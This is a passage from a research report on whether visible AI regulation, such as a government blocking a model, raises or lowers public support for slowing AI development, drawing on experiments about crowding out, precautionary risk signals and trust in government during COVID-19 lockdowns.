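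n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in support in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 65% to 68%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2176) / 0.03² ≈ 3,880

Detecting a fall from 65% to 62% would require about 4,030 people per group, so 4,000 per group is a reasonable target for a change in either direction.

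The total depends on which comparison matters. To estimate the average effect of blocking the model, researchers can combine the groups that read about a competent agency with those that read about a failing one. To learn whether the effect depends on competence, they must estimate it separately for each kind of agency and subtract one estimate from the other, which adds up the sampling error of all four groups. The table gives approximate numbers for the four main groups.

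| What the researchers want to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of blocking the model, 3 points | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Effect of blocking it when the agency is competent, 3 points | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Difference between the effects for competent and failing agencies, 6 points | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Difference between the effects for competent and failing agencies, 3 points | 8,000 | 32,000 |

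If action by a competent agency raised support by 3 points and action by a failing one lowered it by 3, the difference would be 6 points. If action by a failing agency had no effect, the difference would be 3 points, and the researchers would need four times as many people to detect it.

Existing experiments are much too small to measure how visible regulation affects public support for slowing AI development. Brodeur and colleagues used five groups averaging about 430 people each. With groups of that size and a yes-or-no question, researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 9 percentage points or more.

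The effect may also be smaller than 3 points. The text about efficient public services raised trust by 0.36 SD. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, one SD more trust in government was associated with 0.16 SD more support for a slowdown, so a 0.36 SD gain in trust would raise support by about 0.06 SD. Starting from 65% support, that is roughly 2 percentage points, and detecting it would require about 8,800 people per group.

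Some participants will not read the report properly. If a fifth of them ignore it, a 3-point effect shrinks to 2.4 points and the researchers need about 6,250 people per group instead of 4,000. Wuttke and colleagues reduced this problem by making participants wait 30 seconds before they could leave each scenario. Testing three slowdown measures also makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this adds about a third to the required sample.

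Researchers could reduce the required sample further by asking the same policy questions a week or two before the experiment. If the earlier answers correlated at 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers would remove about half of the variance between people (0.7² = 0.49) and so roughly halve the sample needed. The gap matters because people who had just answered might repeat their answers to seem consistent.

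A more powerful treatment would need fewer participants. In one of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote a story with an AI system about how a cyberattack on satellites would disrupt their own lives. Their support for satellite security was 0.54 SD higher than among people who read an expert's account of such an attack. In the other experiment, on science funding, the difference was only 0.16 SD, and it came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. Many people know little about AI regulation, so their views on it may also be fairly easy to change. But having participants write stories about a regulator wouldn't test the effect of seeing a headline about one, which is a much more common experience.

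The experiment would be affordable. Wuttke and colleagues paid each participant £0.90 for a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. At that rate, paying 16,000 people would cost £14,400 before the platform's fees. With 4,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 2 points, so a result of zero would rule out a large reassurance effect from a single news report, though not one that built up over years of visible regulation.

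## Experiments on whether earlier action weakens demand for more

Researchers have tested crowding out in environmental and tax policy, but apparently not yet in AI policy. They usually tell some people about a modest step and then ask everyone whether they support a stricter one. In many of these experiments, companies or households took the first step, so the results may not hold when a government acts first. Other experiments test whether a precaution signals danger, by measuring whether people who hear about it become more worried.

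### When a whole industry regulates itself

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) found that voluntary action by companies can sharply reduce support for strict environmental regulation. It surveyed American voters, environmental activists and government officials on subjects such as car fuel efficiency, bluefin tuna and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that may harm bees.

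Participants first read arguments for and against a strict rule and said whether the government should adopt it. They then read about voluntary steps by companies and answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether all or half of the companies took part, and whether the steps were demanding or modest. For cars, the strict rule would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The demanding voluntary step was 50 miles per gallon and the modest one was 40, close to what the law already required.

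The table shows how much support for the strict rules changed on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person considered three subjects, and the ranges cover the separate results for the first, second and third subject. The Audubon Society is an American bird conservation group.

| Group | All companies, demanding steps | All companies, modest steps | Half of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon Society supporters (2,374) | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
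| Signers of a climate petition (1,722) | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials (923) | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

Even committed activists lost much of their enthusiasm for a strict rule when every company acted, but hardly any when only half did. The officials reacted less strongly, but their views may matter more because they write or carry out the rules.

Voters also became less supportive, and they were easier than activists to satisfy with modest steps. In two further experiments in March 2018, each with about 2,000 people, support for banning neonicotinoids or the sale of bluefin tuna fell by about the same amount whether the companies' steps were demanding or modest. The modest step on neonicotinoids was free training for farmers in using them safely, which went only slightly beyond existing rules. Malhotra (2019) concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing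 may be effective", meaning that companies can head off regulation by looking greener than they are, as long as they all do it.

These results don't show that anyone became complacent. A driver who thinks cars should get 50 miles per gallon might accept a rule requiring 60 when the alternative is no improvement, then reject it once every company has promised 50. This driver is like the middle group of voters in the earlier thermostat example.

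The experiments also asked people to assume that companies took the steps. Outside an experiment, voters have to decide whether to believe a company's promise, and most American voters do not trust technology executives to regulate their own industry. A voluntary AI safety code would therefore probably reduce support for licensing by less than these scenarios suggest.

### One company's pledge

A pledge from a single company seems to make little difference. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, by Kim, Macey and Underhill, describes two experiments with over 2,800 participants, a sample designed to represent the US population. ESG, short for "environmental, social and governance", is a common label for companies' voluntary efforts in those areas.

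The first experiment was about laws that require a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Some also read that the company supported such a law, and others that it opposed one. Both statements were true, since Coca-Cola had done each in different places. The pledges made the company look more moral and more credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law and did not make Coca-Cola's position on it more persuasive.

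Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment so that opinion should be easy to move. They returned to neonicotinoids, an obscure subject on which earlier work had found the most crowding out. Some participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth had endorsed. All participants read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Support for regulation was still about 3 points out of 100 higher among those who had read about Walmart. When the researchers compared the same people before and after reading, the rise was about 5 points.

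Kim and colleagues consider this too small to matter in practice. But three points was about a seventh of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would raise support on a yes-or-no question from 65% to about 70%, which could decide a close vote.

The small total effect may combine two larger ones that pull in opposite directions. People who read about Walmart were more likely to believe that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, and people who believed this supported regulation less. Those who read about Walmart also thought the company was less likely to fight the regulations, which made new rules look more feasible, and people who saw the rules as more feasible supported regulation more. For example, the observed 3-point total could be a gain of 8 points from the second effect minus a loss of 5 from the first. With a different company or problem, the first effect could be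 larger, and support for regulation would fall.

This resembles the two-path formula for AI, except that "feasible" here meant that a powerful company would not stand in the way, not that officials could enforce a rule. Kim and colleagues also randomised what people read but not what they believed, so the link between each belief and support is a correlation. People who already disliked regulation may have been quicker to conclude that the problem was being fixed.

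Dana and Nadler also found, in an experiment published in 2019, that company action can raise support for regulation. According to Kim and colleagues, commitments by individual firms moderately increased support for government regulation, particularly among conservatives. Conservatives may object to regulation partly because they expect it to harm business, and a company that accepts a rule's goal weakens that objection. If so, an AI company that voluntarily submitted its models to outside tests might make licensing more acceptable to the people most opposed to it.

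This fits the earlier finding that action by half an industry changes little. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which an entire industry acts, and found no crowding out in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a drop that was only marginally significant.

It is unclear why the two teams disagree. Company pledges have become so common that many people may already assume an industry is doing something, in which case hearing it from a researcher adds little. The replication covered the general public, so it does not test the larger effects among activists and officials. Among ordinary voters, voluntary action probably weakens demand for further action only slightly.

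### Small steps that displace larger ones

People's own actions can also make them feel that a problem is being dealt with. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) describes how Seth Werfel, then a Stanford graduate student, used the campaign to test whether remembering their own efforts to save electricity affects people's support for a higher tax on carbon emissions.

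Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and gave half of them a checklist on which to tick the energy-saving actions they had taken. Those who received it were about 13% less likely to support the tax. They also tended to say that individual action mattered more than government action, and that saving energy should not be a top national priority. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it before, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

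Werfel thinks the checklist made people feel they had done enough. A checklist with just one very easy action had no effect, which supports this idea. But people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, even though agreeing with a statement saves no energy. Ticking the box may have made them feel like good citizens who owed nothing more, but Werfel's direct test of this was inconclusive.

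A New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", or small rural properties, had a similar result. In Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, owners who read about the importance of individual action to save energy and reduce waste were less supportive of climate policy for farming than owners who read nothing. The text was less likely to reduce support for policies to protect wildlife, so it seems to have reduced support for government action on the same problem more than for government action in general.

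Other researchers have found that this effect is rare. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour seldom reduces support for climate policy and can even increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. The carbon tax in Werfel's study may have looked like a cost to households. The costs of a pause in AI development would fall first on AI companies, which should make crowding out less likely, at least until opponents persuade voters that they too would lose something.

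Household action is a poor analogy for AI regulation because personal effort can't make a powerful AI model safer. Six experiments on "nudges" offer a closer comparison, because participants considered a weak public policy alongside a strong one. A nudge steers people towards an option but leaves them free to refuse it. The weak policy in most of the experiments was to sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and the strong one was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon.

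In the simplest version, some participants decided only whether to adopt the tax. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In some later versions, everyone decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which came first. The table compares support for the tax between people who considered it alone or first and people who considered the nudge alongside it or before it.

| Strong policy and participants | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
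|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax with its costs emphasised, 399 people | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, 409 people | 61% | 43% |
| Higher tax for social security, 401 people | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, 321 alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The second and third differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but all six were in the same direction. Training in public policy did not prevent the effect, and just over half of the alumni in the experiment had held a job in which they influenced policy. About 86% of people in the general sample supported the green nudge whether or not they had considered the tax first, so people were not simply tired of adopting policies.

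Another of the experiments shows that an alternative policy reduces support for the carbon tax only if both address the same problem. Support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the alternative was the green nudge, but was still 44% when it was a nudge to save for retirement.

These experiments also help interpret the 42-point drop in support for a temporary AI ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Respondents there had to choose between the ban and guardrails, so people who wanted both counted as opponents of the ban. Participants in the nudge experiments could choose both policies, and support for the stronger one still fell, though by much less.

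Part of the reason was that people overestimated the nudge's effect. In the first experiment they rated it about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions much more. In the final experiment, which had 757 participants, 70% supported the tax when they considered it first, and 60% did when they considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first, but read that it would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. Of this group, 72% supported the tax. The added information hardly changed support for the nudge, which was 79% with it and 82% without it. Telling people that carbon tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well, raising support for the carbon tax to 73%.

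A false belief is easier to correct than a preference for mild policies. If people stop asking for AI licensing because they think a reporting law has solved the problem, explaining accurately what that law covers could restore their support. It would not change the minds of people who understand the law and consider it sufficient.

The effects are also large enough to be worth testing for. If an existing AI law lowered support for licensing from 65% to 55%, researchers could detect the fall with about 370 people per group. They would need about 4,000 per group to detect a change of 3 points.

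### Whether precaution alarms people

One experiment has tested the danger signal with AI regulation. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI regulations. The information made the managers more aware of ethical issues with AI. But managers have a practical reason to pay attention, since they might have to comply with the rules, and a voter reading the same news might be indifferent. The regulations were also only proposals, and the managers did not say whether they wanted AI development to slow down.

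The fullest evidence comes from research on mobile phones. Health authorities generally regard radiation from phones and their masts as safe within existing limits, but some recommend precautions in case they are wrong. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether such precautions calm or frighten people.

In the first experiment, 246 mostly young people at the University of Innsbruck in Austria read that scientists were debating the risks and that an international commission considered existing limits adequate. In three-quarters of the conditions, the text also mentioned a precaution. Either the commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, or local communities wanted masts kept away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in some places. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale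 how threatened they felt.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than people who did not, and the type of precaution made little difference. The texts had a modest effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Half of the texts also included a sentence saying that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this had no detectable effect. So people seem to have taken more notice of what officials and communities did or demanded than of a general statement that scientists were unsure.

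A second experiment, with 84 people, used a different precaution, in which local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. This lowered trust that public health was protected but did not significantly change how threatened people felt. The size of the fall in trust is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Participants also had reason to be suspicious, because they read that existing limits were adequate and then read about a further precaution. An AI regulator that declared a model safe while ordering extra tests might provoke the same reaction.

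Later experiments partly confirmed these results. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) reported that, among 639 people surveyed at two Swiss universities, precautions again raised concern and did not increase trust. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) extended the test to 3,902 students in nine countries, and the effects differed by country.

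In *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, Böhmert (2018) combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that precautionary advice makes mobile phones and masts seem riskier. But in Böhmert's own experiments, the advice did not make people anxious or lead them to report more symptoms after sitting near a fake Wi-Fi antenna. Böhmert considers the rise in perceived risk too small to have further effects. If visible AI regulation raised perceived danger by a similarly small amount, it would probably add very little support for a pause.

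Most of this advice told people how to protect themselves, for example by using a headset, whereas an order to a company requires nothing of the public. Phone users who had never worried about radiation learned something new when they heard that officials were taking precautions. But many Americans already think AI is dangerous and have heard its developers say so. They would learn less from a blocked release, unless it came with evidence about a particular model.

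Assurances of safety can also alarm people. In two experiments, with 141 and 411 people, participants read an announcement that a shipment of mining waste would pass through their area. Those who also read an assurance that it was safe expected more harm from it than the control groups did.

One of Böhmert's experiments improved on the usual measure of danger by asking people separately how risky phones would be with and without precautions. The rating without precautions clearly rose when people were told why the precautions worked. Separate questions would also help in studies of AI, because a new law could make people think that unregulated AI is more dangerous and that regulated AI is safer. A single question about danger would mix the two and might show no change. People who held both views would have a strong reason to keep the law, though not necessarily to ask for another.

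### Breadth, sufficiency and salience

The number of companies that take part seems to matter a great deal, at least to officials. Malhotra and colleagues asked another 608 government officials about strict rules on four subjects and varied the share of companies that acted voluntarily. The table gives the average change in support on the same 0-to-100 scale.

| Companies taking part | Change in support for a strict rule |
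|---|---|
| 50% | −3 |
| 55% | −1 |
| 75% | −5 |
| 95% | −8 |
| 100% | −13 |

The last 5% of companies accounted for about 5 of the 13 points. On car fuel efficiency the difference was bigger, with the fall growing from 6 points to 15. An official may reason that a law is worth having as long as any company refuses to join, because the law would bind that company too. The argument is even stronger for AI, where one reckless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are. A voluntary code that left out Chinese companies, or small developers who publish their models' weights, would therefore probably do little to reduce support for a slowdown among people who know about the gap.

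A law, by contrast, covers every company in the country by default. If voters notice who has to comply but not what the rules require, a weak law could reduce support for a strong one more than a voluntary code could. But it would also show that the government can pass a law over the industry's objections, which should make further laws look more feasible. A company's pledge is only indirect evidence of that. The company experiments don't show which effect would be larger, so their overall results, whether a fall of 13 points or a rise of 3, should not be used to forecast the effect of government action.

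National laws also have limited reach. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally preferred international AI rules to national ones, and people with that preference may see a law in their own country as a partial solution.

What people think the first step has achieved also affects their support for more. Support for the carbon tax fell when people overestimated the nudge and recovered when they learned how little it would do. But Montfort et al. (2023) found that Swiss voters who thought earlier climate policies had brought effective benefits were more likely to support higher carbon prices, particularly if they were conservative. This is a correlation, and voters who favour climate policy may judge its record generously. The two results are compatible if people want more of what works as long as they think part of the problem remains, in which case governments would not need to play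 down what their policies achieve.

An AI regulator could test this by publishing both its successes and the dangers it has no power to address. Raimi (2021) gives related advice in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, suggesting that people who promote green habits present each one as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. It is unknown whether this would work for a government describing its own laws. Politicians also have a reason not to try it, since they usually want credit for having dealt with a problem.

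The evidence on salience (how prominent a subject is in people's minds) is weaker. Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids for their second experiment because few people have firm views about them. They found a small change, after finding none in their experiment on plastic bottles. But the two experiments also differed in the company, the proposed laws and the number of participants, and neither varied salience itself.

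AI is now a prominent subject, so another news report about regulation might not change how people feel about AI. Specific measures, especially compute limits, are much less familiar. A weak law could therefore reduce support for licensing or a compute limit without changing how worried people are about AI.

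## Public opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed shops and ordered whole populations to stay at home. Few government actions have been so visible or so costly, and several surveys were already running when these measures began. The surveys recorded reactions to real decisions, whereas participants in most experiments on crowding out only read about imagined ones. But governments acted just as the virus was spreading fastest, so people could have been reacting to either the policy or the danger.

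### Why trust rose during the first lockdowns

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used a survey that was under way in 15 Western European countries in March 2020. Seven of those countries, including Italy, France and the United Kingdom, began a national lockdown during the survey. The survey company had emailed its invitations in batches, so whether someone answered before or after the lockdown began was largely chance. Those who answered afterwards rated their trust in government about 3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. They were also about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president.

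To separate the policy from the virus, Bol and colleagues fitted a regression that, in simplified form, was

trust = a + b × lockdown + c × deaths + d × days

Here "lockdown" is 0 before the lockdown and 1 after it, "deaths" is the country's reported COVID-19 deaths, and "days" is the days since the survey began. The lockdown effect is b, the jump in trust that neither the death toll nor a steady trend explains. If the crisis itself had made people rally behind their leaders, c or d should have been clearly positive. Neither was, so Bol and colleagues concluded that people were rewarding governments for the lockdowns.

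*Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Schraff, 2020) used a Dutch household survey conducted the same month and reached the opposite conclusion. Infections were growing exponentially, so there was no reason to expect fear, or any trust it produced, to rise in a straight line. When Schraff allowed the time trend to curve, the lockdown effect disappeared, but the number of infections still predicted trust.

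An invented example shows how the assumed shape of the trend affects the estimated effect of a lockdown. Suppose average trust over six days is 50, 51, 53, 57, 59 and 60, a lockdown begins between the third and fourth days, and fear of infection causes the whole rise. A model with a straight trend would estimate a steady rise of 1.5 points a day and wrongly attribute another 2.8 points to the lockdown. But the same numbers could arise if the lockdown really did add 2.8 points, because that model matches all six days to within about a third of a point. A curved trend would then hide a real effect. The statistics alone cannot establish whether the lockdown raised trust.

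Other Dutch studies also disagree. *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* uses a before-and-after design with a comparison group and estimates that the lockdown raised trust in government by 18%. *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag* (2023) describes a survey of the same people days before the first lockdown, during it and several months later, and finds that fear of infection was part of the reason trust rose. However, the Netherlands was only one of seven countries in Bol and colleagues' analysis, and their results were similar whichever one they left out.

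Trust in a government can rise before it has done much. Italy imposed Europe's first national lockdown on 9 March 2020, while a survey was running in France, Germany, Poland and Spain. De Vries, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis signaling*, compared answers from before and after that date and found that support for the government rose in the four countries. The rise remained when they looked only at the days before each country's own lockdown. Because people had little new evidence of how well their own leaders would cope, De Vries and colleagues think the Italian lockdown alerted them to the danger and they turned to their governments for protection.

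A jump in trust is therefore weak evidence that people have come to think officials are competent. If trust in the US government rose after it blocked an AI model, some of the rise might come from alarm about the model. News that another country had blocked the model might also cause alarm and raise trust in the US government.

A minor action might have no effect on trust, even during a crisis that dominates the news. Bol and colleagues found a measurable change in political support after lockdowns, the most drastic measure, but no change when they repeated their analysis with school and workplace closures.

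### Lockdowns as a sign of danger

The best evidence that government action can alarm people comes from a survey that the polling company YouGov was running when the British government announced its first lockdown. *Rallying in fear?* (Eggers and Harding, 2022) compares the answers people gave before and after the announcement that day. Infections can hardly have changed people's minds within hours, so this design separates the effect of the policy from that of the virus much better than a comparison over several weeks would. The announcement made people more supportive of the government's response and more concerned about the pandemic. Concern rose most among those who had been least concerned, as one would expect if they were learning something new.

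Both changes would add to support for restrictions in the two-path formula. But leaders usually announced lockdowns in televised speeches, and what they said about the virus may have caused some of the alarm.

Psychologists at the universities of Cardiff, Bath and Essex asked people directly how they judged the threat of COVID-19. Many reasoned that the virus must be serious if the government was taking such drastic measures, and the more strongly people reasoned this way, the more they supported the lockdown. According to the University of Bath, the study surveyed only 212 people in June 2020 and 150 of them again that December. People who already supported the lockdown may also have been more inclined to treat it as evidence of danger.

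In an American experiment from June 2020, by contrast, the strictness of the policy hardly affected fear. The 5,461 participants read scenarios about an outbreak in which the state government did nothing, restricted large gatherings or ordered people to stay at home. The outcome mattered most. News that infections had fallen two weeks later reduced fear by 30 to 35 percentage points, and a successful outcome raised approval of the state government by 26 points.

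The British and American results are compatible. The American participants read scenarios that specified how many people were infected and how fast the disease was spreading, so they did not need to infer the danger from the government's response. Britons in March 2020 knew much less. Blocking an AI model should likewise alarm people more when they know little else about the model.

Over a longer period, trust in institutions may calm people. Roccato, Colloca and colleagues surveyed 1,070 Italians three times and found that increased trust reduced anxiety (*Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust*, 2021). The same government action could therefore alarm people at first and reassure them weeks later, and a survey experiment that ends after ten minutes would detect only the alarm.

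Using daily British surveys, Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2020) found in *How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms* that the lockdown law also drastically changed people's perceptions of the social norms on keeping their distance, mostly by giving them information about those norms. An AI law might similarly persuade people who privately favour a slowdown that their view is normal. This would raise support without changing how dangerous they think AI is or how competent they think the government is.

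### Whether trust made people more careful

There is some evidence that people who trust the government are more willing to follow its rules, but also that they feel safer and take fewer precautions. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, reports that trust was associated with higher compliance and lower death rates. Bargain and Aminjonov, among the first to study the link, argued that trust came before compliance. But the review also describes a study of several countries in which people who trusted their government more thought the virus was less of a risk. Wong and Jensen feared that high trust in Singapore in 2020 was lowering perceived risk and leading people to take fewer precautions. *Risk-driven or authority-based?* reports that in China, perceived risk was less strongly linked to compliance among people who trusted the government or experts more.

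Mobile phone location data suggest that the two effects may roughly cancel out. Across 50 countries, those with high trust in institutions did not differ meaningfully from the rest in how much people first cut back on going out or how quickly they returned to their old habits. This may be because trusting people were more willing to obey but less afraid, as when a and br are about equal in the two-path formula.

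Trust in other people made a clearer difference. About six months after the first compulsory measures, visits to shops and places of recreation had recovered by about 15 percentage points more in countries where people tended to distrust each other. Social distancing does little to stop an epidemic unless others do it too. A pause in AI development has the same weakness, so support for one may depend on whether people expect foreign governments and rival companies to comply, as well as on what they think of their own government.

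In surveys in Austria, Britain and Germany between April 2020 and February 2021, trust in government was strongly associated with compliance with restrictions only among people who had little fear of the virus, according to The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions*. Frightened people presumably stayed at home whatever they thought of their government. This result may not apply to AI, because people cannot avoid a dangerous AI system by staying indoors. They would need a government able to control it, so the government's perceived competence could matter most to the people who are most afraid.

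### Whether masks and vaccines made people careless

If protection makes people careless, they should have taken more risks once they had masks and vaccines. At first sight, the data on masks fit this prediction. In surveys of nearly 240,000 people in 14 countries over the first five to six months of restrictions, mask wearing rose by 0.73 points on a five-point scale, after adjusting for how strict the rules were, while avoidance of gatherings fell by 0.68 points.

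But people then began to avoid gatherings slightly more, even as mask wearing kept rising. If masks had been the main reason avoidance fell earlier, it should have kept falling. A simpler explanation is that wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, whereas staying away from friends gets harder. These are population averages, so they cannot show whether the people who started wearing masks were the ones who went out more.

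The evidence is mixed on whether vaccines made people less careful, but the better comparison, from a British study, suggests that they did not. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* reports that pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden took fewer precautions as the pandemic went on. Vaccination was widespread by the last survey, in December 2021, so the women may have felt that precautions were less necessary, but they may also have grown tired of them. The British study, which the article cites, compared people's compliance before and after vaccination and found no fall. Compliance rose over the same period.

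This is modest evidence against a strong reassurance effect. A vaccine gives people good reason to feel safer, yet the British recipients continued to follow the rules. They could also see that the virus was still spreading, however, and most people would have no comparable sign of the remaining danger after a new AI law.

### How support changed as restrictions continued

People's willingness to endure restrictions declined but did not collapse. Phone data from 124 countries show that people spent much more time at home in the first month of restrictions. Five months later, 44% of that increase had disappeared, even after adjusting for changes in the rules. The decline slowed over time, and a small rebound followed in late 2020.

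Researchers disagree about how much of this was "pandemic fatigue", a gradual loss of motivation to follow health advice. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* describes surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who felt more fatigue reported taking fewer precautions. In an accompanying experiment with 1,584 people, inducing fatigue also reduced their intention to take precautions. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, used movement data from Italy, where the rules differed by region, and found more signs of fatigue under stricter rules. Fatigue may not be the only cause, since people may also have thought the danger was falling or learned how to go out safely.

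*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* describes a study of 20,475 people in the Netherlands between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures broadly rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, while reported adherence was mostly stable. People's support for a rule may therefore not match whether they obey it.

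Dutch support was higher when the rules were stricter, but this does not necessarily contradict the thermostatic response. The government tightened its rules when infections rose, and the rise in infections would also have raised the level of restriction that people wanted. In Wlezien's terms, P and P* rose together. The respondents were also judging particular measures, such as wearing masks on public transport, rather than saying whether they wanted the government to go further.

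How long a restriction lasts may matter more than how much it covers. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* summarises a German experiment in which people became less willing to accept a lockdown mainly when it was longer, while its extent and flexibility made little difference. People in Spain were also less willing to stay confined for longer periods. If opinion on AI works the same way, a strict six-month pause would be easier to defend than a looser one with no end date. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which might last for decades, would also be hard to sustain. But a pause would not keep anyone from seeing their family, so people would probably tire of it much more slowly than they did of lockdowns.

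People may grow tired of a measure and still think the government was right to adopt it. In one series of British surveys, the share who thought the pandemic restrictions should never have been introduced rose from 4% to only 8% by autumn 2020.

### What happened after visible failures

On 22 May 2020, British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had broken lockdown rules by travelling 420 km to his family's estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. The government defended him. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales to examine how this affected public confidence.

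Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic began to fall in England on the day of the reports. It fell fastest three days later, when Cummings made a televised statement and Google searches for his name peaked. To check that the affair was the cause, Fancourt and colleagues compared England with Scotland and Wales, where people rated their own devolved governments and confidence showed no similar fall. They also found no loss of confidence in the health service or in access to food and medicine, as there might have been if the pandemic had been getting worse. Confidence in the government had still not recovered by mid-June.

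The affair raised more doubts about the government's honesty and fairness than about its skill, since breaking a rule shows little about whether a government can trace infections. Yet people also lowered their rating of the government's ability to handle the pandemic. A conflict of interest at an AI regulator could therefore make the regulator seem less competent too, even if its engineers were as good as before.

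Compliance had already been falling across Britain, and the gap between England and both Scotland and Wales grew over the next three weeks. This fits the idea that lost trust reduces compliance, but the evidence for an effect on compliance is weaker than for an effect on confidence. England was also reopening earlier, which could have encouraged people in England to relax.

Confidence in England had also fallen earlier in May, after the government announced that it would begin reopening society. In Scotland and Wales, where leaders called the plan risky and kept their restrictions, confidence did not clearly fall. So a government can lose public confidence by relaxing rules while people still feel in danger. Repealing an AI safety rule might have the same effect, particularly soon after a serious accident.

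People will apparently accept a drastic measure from a government they think has performed badly if the danger is obvious enough. When the prime minister announced another national lockdown in January 2021, a Savanta poll found that 62% of people thought the government had been too slow to respond to changes in the pandemic. But 87% of 2019 Conservative voters and 76% of 2019 Labour voters supported the new measures. Half of the public had become more concerned about the virus in the previous four days.

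This matches the case in the two-path formula where perceived competence falls but perceived danger rises more, so support stays high. A lockdown, like an AI pause, is also a blunt measure that requires little judgement from officials.

### How long the changes in trust lasted

The early gain in trust faded first among people who had not voted for the governing party. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes this pattern in New Zealand, where a Labour government announced a strict lockdown in March 2020. Satisfaction with the government rose at once among Labour voters and supporters of National, the main opposition party. The rise was larger among National voters, but their satisfaction returned to its earlier level after about 60 days. Labour voters were still more satisfied after five months than they had been before the lockdown.

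By early summer, being reminded of the pandemic could even reduce trust in institutions. *Wind of Change?* reports a survey experiment conducted in Italy, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands in May and June 2020. A randomly chosen group answered questions about COVID-19 first, and then reported much less trust in institutions than people who had not yet answered them. The experiment measured the effect of thinking about the whole crisis, including illness and lost income, so it does not show that the lockdowns themselves reduced trust.

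Some of the best long-term evidence comes from Germany, where researchers had surveyed many of the same people before the pandemic. Trust in political institutions and the media surged in the first year and then fell considerably, according to the University of Oldenburg. Trust in the police and print media also fell, and did not return to its earlier level until spring 2023. Schulz (2025), in *Political trust formation during the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany*, also found that political trust fell sharply after an early peak, and examined how far party loyalty and views of the restrictions could explain the fall.

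Dutch data suggest that the fall in trust had more to do with policy than with financial hardship. Trust declined steeply as people grew unhappy with the government's COVID-19 policies, even though generous economic support left fewer of them struggling to make ends meet. Trust and the perceived threat of the virus also fell together late in the pandemic. If fear had produced part of the early trust, some of that trust would have disappeared as the fear faded, however well the government performed.

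Some of the damage to public trust may have outlasted the emergency. In a later British poll reported by PoliticsHome, 60% were concerned about another pandemic in the near future. While 62% trusted the health service to respond effectively, only 44% trusted the government to do so, and 34% said they would be as likely to support closing schools as they had been in 2020. Without answers to the same questions from before 2020, these figures can't show how much of the distrust came from the pandemic.

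A poll on AI taken the week after a dramatic government action could therefore be a poor guide to opinion a year later. A government that wanted lasting support for a pause would need to keep persuading people, including those who voted for its opponents, after the initial alarm passed.

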